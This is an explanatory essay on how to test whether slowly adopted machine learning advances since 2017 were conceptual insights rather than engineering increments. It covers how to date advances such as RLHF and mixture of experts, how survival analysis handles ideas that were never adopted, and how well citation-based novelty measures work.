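# Classifying machine learning advances since 2017 as engineering increments or conceptual insights

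## Why researchers separate engineering increments from conceptual insights

*Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu et al., 2025) changed one part of an existing method that trains language models by trial and error. Within days of the paper, the researchers' employer, the Chinese company Alibaba, had released models trained with the new version. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini et al., 2017) described the sparse mixture of experts, a network design in which each input activates only a few of many sub-networks. Seven years passed before Google, where most of the researchers had worked, announced a model in its flagship Gemini line that used such a design (Google, 2024).

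The two advances differ in adoption lag, the time from an advance's start date to its first documented use in a leading system. (An advance here is one identifiable change in how developers build or train AI systems, such as a new architecture, training method or scaling rule.) The lag hypothesis is that quickly adopted advances were engineering increments, or easy, local improvements, while slowly adopted ones were conceptual insights, or deeper ideas. Evidence could refute this hypothesis.

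The hypothesis matters for predicting how fast future advances will spread. Some recent techniques have gone from paper to leading system in days or months. But if artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do) needs further insights, and laboratories are slow to adopt insights, then those short lags show how fast laboratories pick up tweaks and are a poor guide to how fast the missing insights would spread. The next insight could still spread quickly if the causes of the long lags of the past have since gone away. Scott Alexander takes roughly this view in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, arguing that most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into scaling up.

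In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes (2026) uses the distinction in a different dispute, about how suddenly a future kind of AI might improve. One school holds that people who try to do a given thing in machine learning soon get close to the best efficiency that their data and hardware allow. Paradigm shifts are an exception because they involve doing something different. The other school expects that there are many undiscovered efficiency improvements, together worth orders of magnitude, which would take thousands of person-years to find. Settling the dispute requires a way to distinguish doing the same thing better from doing something different. Byrnes thinks the history of language models weakly favours the first school, but admits having no experience training them.

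### How developers build a language model

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. The network is in effect a very large formula full of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It processes text as tokens, which Pichai and Hassabis, in *Our next-generation model*, describe as whole words or parts of words (or, in models that handle other media, pieces of images, video or audio). At each position in a text, the network gives every possible next token a probability.

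Training begins with pretraining, in which the developer feeds the network a very large amount of text and compares its probabilities with the tokens that came next. The error measure, called the loss, is the average of −log *p* over all positions, where *p* is the probability that the network gave to the correct token. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one tenth would have a loss of about 2.3 (the natural logarithm of 10) and a perplexity of 10. After each batch of text, an optimizer adjusts the parameters in a direction that should lower the loss. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes pretraining loss as a measure of how well the raw model compresses the information in text.

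A pretrained model continues documents and makes an unreliable assistant. Post-training is the further training that turns it into a useful one. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs, receives a score for them and shifts towards whatever scored well. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score reflects what people prefer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the main method behind reasoning models, a program checks the answer to a mathematics or coding problem. Kaplan points out that pretraining loss does not depend on post-training. An advance in post-training can therefore change what a model is able to do without changing its pretraining loss, which makes it hard to rank all advances on one scale. This problem is growing. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, that year's International AI Safety Report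 found that improvements in capability increasingly focus on post-training.

A network's architecture is the set of operations it performs, their order, and how they connect. Before 2017 the usual architecture for language was the LSTM (long short-term memory), which reads a text one token at a time and carries a running memory forward. Each step depends on the one before, so the work on a single text cannot be spread across many processors at once. The transformer, which Google researchers published in June 2017, dropped the running memory. Its central operation, attention, lets each token's representation draw directly on the tokens before it, with weights that depend on their content. During training, the transformer processes all positions in parallel. Shazeer and colleagues published their mixture of experts in January 2017, before the transformer, so they built it between LSTM layers.

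Researchers count training computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) fitted its trends to training runs from 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP upwards, on transformers with at most 29 million parameters. Kaplan puts most of the Claude models that the AI company Anthropic released in 2026 at no more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, a ceiling ten billion times higher than the smallest of those runs. An experiment that a university can afford may therefore be weak evidence of whether a change helps at the scale where it would matter.

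### Increments, insights and the links between parts

An engineering increment improves part of an existing design without changing the rest of it or the understanding behind it. A conceptual insight changes what a system learns, what it learns from, or the principle by which it learns, so developers must redesign other parts of the system around it.

Normalization is an easy example of an engineering increment. It keeps the numbers inside a network within a manageable range, and developers have replaced one formula for it with another without rethinking anything else. Gundlach and colleagues changed components of this sort one at a time in a small transformer and measured the compute-equivalent gain of each change, which is how many times more training computation the old method would need to match the new one. Most of the gains were below a factor of two. RLHF is closer to a conceptual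 insight. It changed the training goal from predicting text to producing what people prefer, and before developers could use it, they had to collect human judgements and build a way to turn them into scores.

Writers on innovation in manufacturing had long drawn a similar distinction between incremental and radical innovation. *Architectural Innovation* (Henderson and Clark, 1990) argued that this distinction was incomplete. One of its examples was the photocopier company Xerox, whose competitors began offering much smaller and more reliable copiers in the mid-1970s. The new copiers required little new science or engineering, and Xerox had invented the core technologies. It still took the company almost eight years of false starts to release a competitive product, and in that time it lost half its market share.

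In their account, the way the parts fitted together had changed. A product has components, each embodying a core design concept, and an architecture, the set of links between the components. (Architecture has a wider sense here than in machine learning, since it covers any product and all of its parts.) Innovations fall into four types, depending on whether they overturn the concepts and whether they change the links.

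| Type | Core concepts | Links between components | Henderson and Clark's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incremental | Reinforced | Unchanged | A better blade or stronger motor for a ceiling fan |
| Modular | Overturned | Unchanged | A digital telephone dial in place of an analog one |
| Architectural | Reinforced | Changed | A portable fan, for a maker of ceiling fans |
| Radical | Overturned | Changed | Central air conditioning |

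A portable fan has a blade, a motor and a control system, all familiar from the ceiling fan. But it is smaller, and its motor sits in the room beside the blade, so motor size, blade dimensions, housing weight and airflow constrain one another in ways that ceiling-fan makers have never had to consider.

Applied to AI, the scheme separates two properties that the word "tweak" combines. A change is small if it departs little from what people already knew how to do. It is local if engineers can swap it into an existing system without altering the other parts. The sparse mixture of experts looks small because its experts are ordinary feed-forward networks, and the new element is a gate that picks a few of them for each input. But it is far from local. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (Li, 2026) argues that running only some of the experts creates the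 need for extra machinery around the gate, such as loss terms that stop it from overusing a few experts.

The transformer can be seen as the converse case. It replaced the central mechanism inside the network, yet a developer could replace an LSTM with a transformer and go on predicting the next token of the same text with the same loss, which is roughly the comparison that Gundlach and colleagues ran. The transformer is therefore close to a modular innovation if the system is the whole training process, but a radical one if the system is the network alone. Henderson and Clark drew the system's boundary around a manufactured product sold to an end user. Anyone who classifies AI advances also has to choose a boundary and use it consistently.

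Their account also suggests why recent lags might be short. Once an industry settles on a "dominant design", firms stop exploring other arrangements and work on improving the components. Early cars had steam, electric or gasoline engines, but after the gasoline car won, engineers stopped reconsidering the choice with each new model. If the transformer is the dominant design in language modelling, most advances since 2017 would be component improvements that laboratories were already set up to absorb. The short lags would then reflect the period as much as any general rule about ideas.

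Henderson and Clark warn that their distinctions are matters of degree, and engineering increments and conceptual insights are likewise two ends of a range. For example, in the mixture of experts that Jacobs and colleagues proposed in 1991, a gate weighted the outputs of several experts, and usually all of them ran. The 2017 version kept the gate, the experts and the weighted sum, but ran only the few experts with the highest weights, so a network could gain parameters without a matching rise in computation per token. One can defend calling that step either a refinement of an old design or a new principle.

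Three criteria help place an advance on the range from engineering increment to conceptual insight. Novelty is how far the advance departs from earlier work in what the system learns, what it learns from, and the principle by which it learns. Generality is how widely its benefit holds across tasks, network designs and amounts of training computation. Complementary inputs are what else it needs before it becomes useful, such as data, computing power, suitable chips, software or a supporting algorithm.

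A conceptual insight forces redesign, which takes time, so some association between insight and delay follows from the definition. The lag hypothesis is interesting only if insights were slower than the definition alone would imply. To test it fairly, researchers must classify the advances without regard to how long each one took.

### Other causes of a long lag

The lag hypothesis holds that deep ideas are adopted slowly because people need time to understand them, believe in them and rebuild their systems around them. But adoption may also be slow because a technique depends on something not yet available, such as suitable hardware or data. Shazeer and colleagues blamed the disappointing record of earlier sparse networks partly on chips that are much faster at arithmetic than at branching, and partly on datasets of at most 600,000 images, whose labels were hardly enough to train a model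 with millions of parameters. If a missing input caused the delay, the delay isn't evidence that the idea is deep, and adoption should follow fairly soon after the input becomes available.

A correction to a scaling rule illustrates two more causes, the cost of a trial and a gain that appears only at large scale. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues published a rule for dividing a growing computation budget between a larger network and more training text. It favoured the larger network. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that the two should grow in equal proportion, a result usually called Chinchilla after their model. The correction is easy to understand and requires no new component, but it still took years. Byrnes suggests that this was because exposing the error meant paying for a series of massive training runs, and because the error did little damage until runs became very large.

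Gundlach and colleagues calculated how much efficiency the old rule wasted, and their result supports the second suggestion. The two rules perform almost equally well within the range of computation that the 2020 work tested, but their performance diverges above it. The calculation assumes that developers followed each rule in its day, and for many models nobody outside the laboratories knows whether they did. The delay was also in discovering the new rule, before any adoption lag could begin, but the same two obstacles would slow the adoption of a published idea. A laboratory that cannot afford the trial has no evidence for switching, and one that runs the trial on small models may see too little gain to justify it.

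The transformer's advantage over the LSTM also depends on scale. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach one level of loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. An advance is scale-dependent if its compute-equivalent gain changes with the amount of training computation. If scale explains a long lag before an idea is adopted, adoption should track the growth of training runs, regardless of the idea's age.

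These causes can act together. A sparse network might embody a new principle, lack suitable hardware, be very expensive to test and be worth the effort only in a very large model. Its slow adoption would then support the lag hypothesis no more than the rival explanations. Researchers could distinguish the explanations with cases that fit the lag hypothesis poorly, either a deep idea that laboratories adopted immediately or a trivial change that went unused until the right chip was available. Whether a sample includes such cases depends on how researchers select it.

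## Choosing which advances to compare and dating them

A researcher who already knows how long each advance took can make the lag hypothesis look true or false by choosing convenient cases and dates. To guard against this, researchers should decide what counts as one advance and draw up the list before looking at any lags. They should then set a rule for start dates and a rule for adoption dates, and apply both to every case. Ideas that no leading developer adopted should stay on the list.

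### What counts as one advance

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, can count as one advance or as several. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes their training as a loop of sampling several answers to each problem, checking them with a program, and adjusting the parameters to make correct answers more likely. The last step is policy optimization, where a "policy" is the rule a system uses to choose its outputs.

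Reasoning models have a short lag if they are counted as one advance. STaR (the "self-taught reasoner"), which Lambert places among the earliest efforts of this kind on language models, dates from 2022, and OpenAI released o1, the first successful reasoning model, in 2024. The lags differ if sampling, answer checking and policy optimization are counted separately. RLHF already used sampling and policy optimization, so leading models had both by 2022. Policy optimization goes back at least to 1992, which gives it a lag of about 30 years. Only the automatic check was new to leading models in 2024, and Lambert calls learning from whether an answer is correct almost the textbook definition of reinforcement learning.

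One could divide the advance more finely still. Lambert lists ten common practices in training reasoning models, such as dropping problems that the model always or never solves and penalizing answers that run too long. Most of them look like engineering increments, and developers were using them within about a year of o1. Listing each practice separately would add up to ten quick increments to the sample, while counting reasoning models as a single advance would add only one case, arguably a conceptual insight.

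A reasonable rule is to count a change as one advance if a developer could adopt it without the others and if some paper presented it as a main contribution. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards then counts as one advance, separate from the policy optimization it uses. Many of the ten practices probably don't count, because they appear mainly as details in reports on whole models. The rule leaves some hard cases, but it applies the same level of detail to fast and slow advances.

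### Drawing up the list

The easiest way to choose advances is to use an existing list. Alexander lists landmarks in his May 2026 Astral Codex Ten essay and uses their dates to forecast the next paradigm. The AI researcher Jack Morris gives another list in *There are no new ideas in AI* (Freethink, 2025).

| Period | Alexander | Morris |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2017 | Neural networks (1950s), multi-layer perceptron (1967), modern deep learning (2010) | Deep neural networks (2012) |
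| 2017 | Transformer, large language models | Transformer, large language models |
| 2022 | RLHF, chatbots | RLHF |
| 2024 | Chain of thought, test-time compute | Reasoning |

The lists differ most on the early years. Morris starts with AlexNet, a neural network that won an image-recognition competition in 2012, while Alexander dates the start of modern deep learning to 2010 and traces its precursors back to the 1950s.

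Alexander and Morris also describe the 2024 entry differently. Alexander describes models writing out their reasoning and using more computation when they answer. Morris describes a kind of training in which models learn from programs that check their answers. Lambert notes that researchers were already studying ways to use more computation when answering, such as sampling many answers, before o1 appeared. The two versions of the entry could therefore have different start dates.

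A more serious problem is that the dates on each list mark different kinds of events. The lists date the transformer to 2017, when researchers published it, but RLHF to 2022, when it reached a famous product. Lags to ChatGPT computed from these dates would be five years for the transformer, which is Alexander's own count, and zero for RLHF. Even the five-year lag depends on taking ChatGPT as the end point. Morris points out that the transformer led to two well-known language models in 2018, Google's BERT and OpenAI's first GPT. The lag to those models is about one year.

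Both lists also consist of successes that their authors consider important. Morris mentions FlashAttention, a more efficient way to use memory (2022), and speculative decoding, a way to produce text faster (2023), but doesn't count either among his four breakthroughs. A list of breakthroughs suits his purpose but is of little use for testing the lag hypothesis, because it has no increments to compare them with. Neither list includes the mixture of experts or the Chinchilla correction, and each has only three entries from 2017 onwards.

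A better list would start from what researchers were trying before anyone knew which ideas would succeed. Related-work sections in papers from the time are one source. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes several alternatives to its own approach, RLHF. Some groups rewarded models for high scores on automatic measures of translation or summary quality. Others learned a measure of coherence from existing text and used that as the reward, and one group asked people what a dialogue system should have said and trained it on their answers. A researcher could list all of these alongside RLHF before checking which ones leading developers adopted. The list would still favour ideas that Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues knew about and thought relevant.

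### Five start dates for RLHF

The choice of start date can change a lag greatly, as with RLHF. Its best-known use is ChatGPT, which OpenAI announced on 30 November 2022 in *Introducing ChatGPT*. OpenAI wrote there that it trained ChatGPT with RLHF, using the same methods as for its earlier InstructGPT models apart from slight differences in data collection.

The earliest plausible start date for RLHF is 1992, when Williams presented REINFORCE in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*. REINFORCE is a class of reinforcement learning algorithms for networks that make their choices partly at random. Williams showed that, on average, the algorithms adjust a network's weights along the gradient of expected reward, and so towards choices that earn more. RLHF later used algorithms of this type, known as policy-gradient methods, for its reinforcement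 learning. But REINFORCE has no human judge and no learned model of what people like, so a lag counted from 1992 measures the age of one ingredient of RLHF. Morris argues that the mechanisms behind all four of the breakthroughs he discusses existed by the 1990s and that the new element each time was a source of data. If researchers dated every advance by its oldest ingredient, nearly all lags would run to decades, and researchers would learn little from them about adoption.

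Human judgement enters with Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They trained neural networks to play Atari games and control simulated robots. People watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the clip they preferred. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict these choices by giving each clip a score *r*. The predicted probability that a person prefers clip A to clip B was

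*P*(A preferred to B) = e<sup>*r*(A)</sup> / (e<sup>*r*(A)</sup> + e<sup>*r*(B)</sup>).

If A scores one point more than B, for example, the formula gives A a 73% chance of being preferred. The first network then used reinforcement learning to learn behaviour that earned high scores. When real people were the judges, the experiments took between 30 minutes and five hours of their time.

Christiano and colleagues' paper contains all the essential parts of RLHF, but they acknowledge that others had considered the basic approach before. They say their algorithm follows work by Akrour and colleagues from 2012 and 2014, which assumed that the reward was a simple function of hand-coded features. They also cite experiments with human feedback going back to 2009. Dating RLHF from 2009 would make the lag to ChatGPT about 13 years.

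A third possible start is the first use of the method on a pretrained language model. In September 2019, Ziegler and colleagues applied it to a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. They added a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, because optimizing for the reward alone can produce incoherent text. With only 5,000 human comparisons, the model learned to continue stories in a positive or vividly descriptive style, and people preferred its continuations to the original model's at least 86% of the time. The results on summaries were weaker. After 60,000 comparisons, the model mostly copied whole sentences from the source, and people did not prefer its summaries to a baseline that copied the first three sentences.

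Even this "first" needs qualifying, because Ziegler and colleagues cite a 2018 project that used human evaluations as rewards in translation, and another group was working on summaries at the same time as they were.

In September 2020, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al.) reported a stronger result on summaries, using models with up to 6.7 billion parameters and closer supervision of the human judges. People preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had learned only by imitating human summaries.

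The latest candidate is InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). Its contribution was to extend the method from summaries to the broad range of requests that OpenAI's customers were sending. Ouyang and colleagues attribute the technique to the 2017 work and say that their method follows the two language papers of 2019 and 2020. Morris's statement that this was, "to my knowledge", the first proposal of RLHF is therefore incorrect.

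| Start date | Event | Time to ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Williams presents REINFORCE | About 30 years |
| June 2017 | Christiano and colleagues learn from human preferences in games and simulated robotics | About 5.5 years |
| September 2019 | Ziegler and colleagues apply the method to GPT-2 | About 3.2 years |
| September 2020 | Stiennon and colleagues apply it to larger models that summarize text | About 2.2 years |
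| March 2022 | Ouyang and colleagues publish the InstructGPT paper | About 9 months |

The longest of these lags is about 40 times the shortest. RLHF is closer to a conceptual insight, so a lag of 30 years would support the lag hypothesis and a lag of nine months would count against it. Without a rule for choosing start dates, the same advance could be used as evidence for or against the hypothesis.

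### When a leading model first used it

ChatGPT, which made RLHF famous, may not have been the first leading model to use it. On 27 January 2022, OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) announced that InstructGPT models had become the default on the company's API, which outside developers use to access its models. Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) reported the change the same day. In the announcement, OpenAI called RLHF "an existing technique". Its researchers submitted *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* five weeks later, on 4 March, so the lag from paper to API release would be negative.

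January 2022 is a doubtful adoption date, however, because OpenAI added in a footnote that the models on its API were trained with a similar but slightly different method. Scale AI, which supplied OpenAI with human feedback, published *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?*, which describes davinci-003 as a true RLHF model. OpenAI released davinci-003 on 28 November 2022. The preceding model, davinci-002, had learned by imitating answers that people wrote and model outputs that people had rated highly. This training used human feedback but no reinforcement learning against a reward model. An earlier InstructGPT model, which OpenAI deployed in January 2021, had learned only from human demonstrations.

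The safest date for RLHF is therefore November 2022. Choosing between davinci-003 and ChatGPT hardly affects the date, since they appeared two days apart. If the advance were defined as "training on human ratings of model outputs", January 2022 would be the better choice, so researchers need to define each advance before dating it.

### Ideas that nobody adopted

People notice the history of ideas that succeed, as RLHF did. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a simpler alternative to RLHF, trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. According to Lambert, researchers released DPO in May 2023, the open model Zephyr-β used it by October, and Meta later used DPO or a variant of it in Llama 3 Instruct. An earlier method of the same kind, SLiC-HF, did not catch on. A researcher working backwards from today's well-known models would find DPO and the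 short lag between its release and adoption, but would probably miss SLiC-HF.

A constructed example shows how much this can distort an average. Suppose a researcher follows ten ideas for six years. Leading developers adopt four of them, after 1, 2, 2 and 5 years, and do not adopt the other six. The mean lag for the four adopted ideas is 2.5 years, so someone who studied only those four might conclude that a new idea usually reaches leading models in two or three years. But the median time to adoption for all ten is the time by which developers have adopted half of them. Since developers adopted only four in six years, the median must be more than six years, if they ever adopt a fifth.

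Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive. They cannot record a time of death for these patients, but leaving them out would make the disease look deadlier than it is. Survival analysis includes them by using the fact that each lived at least until the end of the trial. Similarly, each of the six unadopted ideas has a waiting time of at least six years.

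The usual calculation is the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which tracks the share of ideas not yet adopted. After one year, developers have adopted one of ten ideas, so the share is 90%. At two years they adopt two of the remaining nine, which leaves 90% × 7/9 = 70%. At five years they adopt one of the remaining seven, which leaves 70% × 6/7 = 60%. The median is the time at which the share falls to 50%, but it is still 60% when the study ends.

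When the researcher follows every idea for the same six years, simple counting gives the same answer as this method. The method becomes useful when ideas have different ages, as AI advances do. Suppose one of the six unadopted ideas was only three years old when the study ended. It counts as waiting at years one and two, but nobody knows whether it would still have been waiting at year five. The researcher therefore uses its three years of evidence, then removes it from the count without treating it as a failure. That leaves six ideas waiting at year five, so the last step becomes 70% × 5/6, or about 58%.

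Comparing only adopted ideas would make lags appear to have become shorter even if they had not. As of December 2026, any idea from 2025 that a leading model already uses must have a lag of less than two years. Ideas from 2025 that take longer to be adopted are not yet in the comparison.

Survival analysis assumes that ideas that leave the study early have similar prospects to those that remain. If developers have become faster at adopting ideas, pooling old and new ones will overstate the wait for the new ones, so researchers should also compare ideas of similar age within each period. Some ideas will never reach a leading model because a better method has replaced them, and a longer study would not produce an adoption date for them.

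### The rules for dates

Each advance has two start dates, one for its first statement and one for its first workable form. The first statement is the earliest publication that describes the whole advance rather than just an ingredient, even if it tests the idea only on toy problems. The first workable form is the earliest published version that beats existing alternatives on at least one task, in the kind of system where the advance is later used.

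An idea's adoption date is the date of its first documented use in a leading model, one that belongs to its developer's flagship line or ranks among the most capable of its kind at release. Developers do not disclose every technique they use, so an idea may have been adopted earlier than its recorded date. Ideas with no documented use in a leading model stay in the sample, and their waiting times run to the present.

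For RLHF, the advance includes a neural network that learns to predict human preferences, since OpenAI used one in davinci-003 and ChatGPT. On this definition, the idea was first stated in June 2017 and first took a workable form in September 2019, when Ziegler and colleagues got it to work for the style of a text, though not yet for summaries. The lags to November 2022 are about five and a half years and just over three. Researchers spent more than two of those years getting the idea to work on language models, and that delay is little evidence of how quickly leading developers adopt a method that already works.

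## Judging whether an idea was new

Once an advance has a start date, raters can judge how new it was on that date. They should ignore how long adoption took and whether the idea eventually became dominant in the field.

Researchers who study science measure a paper's novelty in four main ways. They look for unusual combinations of references, check whether later papers stop citing earlier work, analyse the paper's text, or ask experts. None of these methods was designed to detect conceptual insights in machine learning, so each is at best an indirect measure of the novelty that matters here.

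### Unusual combinations of references

Many new ideas combine existing ones, and a paper's reference list is a rough record of what its authors combined. Uzzi and colleagues turned this into a score, called atypicality, in 2013. For every pair of journals in the list, they counted how many papers cite both. They then compared the count with what they got after swapping references between papers at random:

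*z* = (observed count − expected count) / σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the count across the random swaps. If 20 papers cite both journals, chance predicts 50 and σ is 10, then *z* is −3 and the pairing is unusual. A paper's score is the tenth percentile of its *z* values, so a paper can count as novel even if most of its pairs are ordinary.

Atypicality misses some famous ideas. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Innovation by Displacement*, give the example of Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers, which laid the foundation for computer science. Turing cited Gödel, Church and other standard works in logic, so the paper scores as highly conventional. The score is also hard to apply to machine learning because it uses journals, and machine learning researchers publish much of their work at conferences. Li and colleagues left out the transformer paper's atypicality for this reason.

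*Bias against novelty in science* (Wang, Veugelers and Stephan, 2017) instead counts pairs of journals that no earlier paper had cited together, giving more weight to pairs that were harder to connect. *A Review on the Novelty Measurements of Academic Papers* (Zhao and Zhang, 2025) describes a comparison in which Uzzi's score agreed with expert assessments of published papers but Wang's did not. Another group found that Uzzi's score overlaps with interdisciplinarity, so a paper that applies a standard neural network to an unfamiliar branch of biology could score higher than one that changes how neural networks learn.

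### Displacement of earlier work

The disruption index measures whether later researchers cite a new paper instead of the work it built on. Its formula is

*D* = (*n*<sub>f</sub> − *n*<sub>b</sub>) / (*n*<sub>f</sub> + *n*<sub>b</sub> + *n*<sub>k</sub>).

Here *n*<sub>f</sub> is the number of later papers that cite the new paper but none of its sources, *n*<sub>b</sub> is the number that cite both the new paper and at least one source, and *n*<sub>k</sub> is the number that cite at least one source but not the new paper. Suppose 60 later papers cite only the new paper, 30 cite it and its sources, and 10 cite only the sources. Then *D* = (60 − 30) / (60 + 30 + 10) = 0.3. The index runs from −1, when all the later papers cite both the new paper and its sources, to +1, when they all cite only the new paper.

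*D* depends partly on how often the sources are cited. If 910 papers cited only the sources instead of 10, *D* would fall to 30/1,000, or 0.03, even though the same papers cited the new one in the same way. An idea that builds on very popular work can therefore score near zero even if it changes the practice of everyone who adopts it.

Li and colleagues checked the index against the judgments of 20 researchers from nine disciplines, who nominated 190 papers as disrupting or consolidating their fields. The disruptive papers had an average *D* of 0.21, which is in the top 1% of all papers, and the consolidating papers averaged −0.011. The index and the researchers agreed well, but the researchers already knew the papers' reputations. The result shows that the index matches a paper's later reputation, which may differ from how new the paper was when it appeared.

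The index has a mixed record on language models. Li and colleagues calculated a *D* of 0.46 for the transformer paper, whose most-cited reference is the LSTM paper it displaced. But *Citations Are Late* (Ustyuzhanin, Trofimova and Zuenko, 2026) used the same citation database and found the transformer paper's record too fragmented to score. BERT scored −0.06, and an earlier paper that brought attention to machine translation scored +0.10. In its sample of language papers, the share using recurrent networks such as the LSTM fell from 43% in 2016 to 7% in 2022, while the transformer's share rose from zero to 47%, but three versions of the disruption index stayed close to zero throughout.

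Another obstacle is that the usual version of the index counts citations over five years, so nobody could have scored a 2017 paper before 2022 or the reasoning models of 2024 yet. Even five years may be too short, since Lin, Evans and Wu (2021) found in *New Directions in Science Emerge from Disconnection and Discord* that scores typically take ten years or longer to settle.

The main objection to using *D* to test the lag hypothesis is that *D* depends on later success, and waiting would not change that. When leading developers adopt a technique, more researchers work on it and cite it, many without citing its sources. Adoption can then raise the score that is supposed to help explain adoption. Atypicality avoids this problem because researchers can calculate it on the day a paper appears.

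### Four measures and 36,113 submissions

Huang (2026), in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, compared four measures on papers submitted between 2017 and 2025 to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major machine learning conference. ICLR publishes reviewers' scores for both accepted and rejected papers, which journals rarely do.

Besides the disruption index, Huang tested a newer measure that follows chains of citations over several generations. An algorithm gives each paper two vectors (lists of numbers), one for the work it draws on and one for the work that draws on it. The score is one minus the cosine similarity of the two vectors, so it is higher when they are less similar. A third measure, node2vec, also uses chains of citations but doesn't account for which paper cited which. For the fourth, the language model GPT-4o mini rated each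 paper's potential for disruption from 0 to 10 based on its title and abstract.

Huang then used AUC (area under the curve) to check how well each measure picked out highly cited papers, meaning the top 2% by citations from other ICLR submissions. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen highly cited paper scores above a randomly chosen other paper, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Measure | What it uses | AUC | Submissions scored |
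|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding disruptiveness | Chains of citations, with direction | 0.83 | 62% |
| Disruption index | Direct citations | 0.60 | 35% |
| node2vec | Chains of citations, without direction | 0.49 | 18% |
| Language model rater | Title and abstract | 0.42 | 100% |

The embedding measure's lead is less impressive than it looks because the measure and the target both come from the same citation network. Its scores for individual papers are also unstable. When Huang generated the chains by a different procedure, the new ranking of papers had a slight negative correlation with the old one. Averages over thousands of papers can be reliable despite that much noise, but someone classifying 20 or 30 advances needs a reliable score for each. The measure also gave low scores to some influential papers that stayed close to their predecessors, including an award-winning 2021 paper on score-based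 generative models, which scored at the 26th percentile.

The language model's 0.42 is not quite a failure, because its instructions distinguished disruption from citation count, quality and novelty, so there was no strong reason for its ratings to predict citations. A bigger concern is that language models disagree with one another. Huang had five models from four companies rate the same 2,000 submissions. Their rankings had an average correlation of 0.60, but the average agreement between their scores, measured by Cohen's kappa, was only 0.28 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). The models often agreed on which of two papers was more disruptive without agreeing on how disruptive either was. If a researcher called every paper above a certain score a conceptual insight, the list would depend heavily on the choice of model.

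Even a single model can classify the same papers inconsistently. Claude Opus 4.6 labelled 50 papers as either disruptive or consolidating, then labelled them again. It called seven disruptive the first time and four the second, but only two were called disruptive both times.

Human reviewers did no better at anticipating disruption. The correlation between their average score for a paper and its later embedding disruptiveness was within 0.005 of zero, and accepted and rejected papers had nearly the same average disruptiveness. Reviewers may be selecting for rigour, immediate contribution and fit with the conference, so Huang doesn't conclude that peer review has failed. Noise in the disruptiveness scores would also weaken any real correlation. 71% of rejected submissions never reappeared elsewhere, so nobody knows what influence they might have had.

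Reviewers also disagree with each other. In an experiment at NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference, two committees independently reviewed 166 submissions and reached different decisions on about 26% of them. Zhao and Zhang add that reviewers tend to be conservative about highly novel work, and that researchers have no agreed set of correct answers for testing measures of novelty.

Even a measure that predicted citations perfectly would not predict adoption. Academics cite papers to give background or to criticize them, and a company can use a method without publishing anything about it. *Technological impact of biomedical research* (Ke, 2020) describes interviews with Belgian inventors that illustrate the gap between citation and use. Of the patents that drew on scientific knowledge, 30% cited no scientific work, and about half of the scientific citations that did appear were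 unimportant or only background. Citation counts are therefore a poor substitute for documented use in a leading model.

### Whether novel work is recognized late

The lag hypothesis would be more plausible for AI if novel ideas were slow to gain recognition across science. Three large studies seem to conflict on whether they are.

Wang and colleagues tracked citations to about 1.06 million articles from 2001, covering all disciplines. Papers that cited new combinations of journals varied more in how often other researchers cited them. According to the researchers' summary in VoxEU, *Bias against novelty science*, these papers were less likely than others to be among the most cited when citations were counted for no more than five years, and became significantly more likely to be only after at least nine.

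Ke found the opposite for patents. The study covered 3.8 million biomedical papers from 1980 to 1999 and the US patents that cited them up to 2012. Ke measured novelty by the share of a paper's pairs of subject terms that no earlier paper had combined. Among papers cited in patents, the first patent citation came an average of 10.1 years after publication for papers with no new pairs, 9.3 years for moderately novel papers and 9.4 years for highly novel ones. After adjustment for field, year and other differences, the first citation came about half a year sooner for highly novel papers. Patents also cited basic research, on cells and animals, sooner than clinical research on people.

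Ke's comparison leaves out the 89% of papers that no patent had cited by 2012. Survival analysis would correct for this and probably strengthen the finding that patents cite novel papers sooner, because novel papers were also more likely to be cited at all. Patents had cited 14% of the highly novel papers and only 8% of those with no new pairs. Ke suggests that novel papers face less competition for attention because they cover less crowded topics.

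Li and colleagues distinguished novelty from disruption in 41 million papers. They used an index that is higher for papers that go unnoticed for years and then attract a burst of citations. The most disruptive 5% of papers scored higher on it than the most atypical 5%. In their account, merely novel papers apply dominant ideas to new topics and get a short burst of attention, while disruptive papers replace a dominant idea and have to overcome the people committed to it and the tools built around it.

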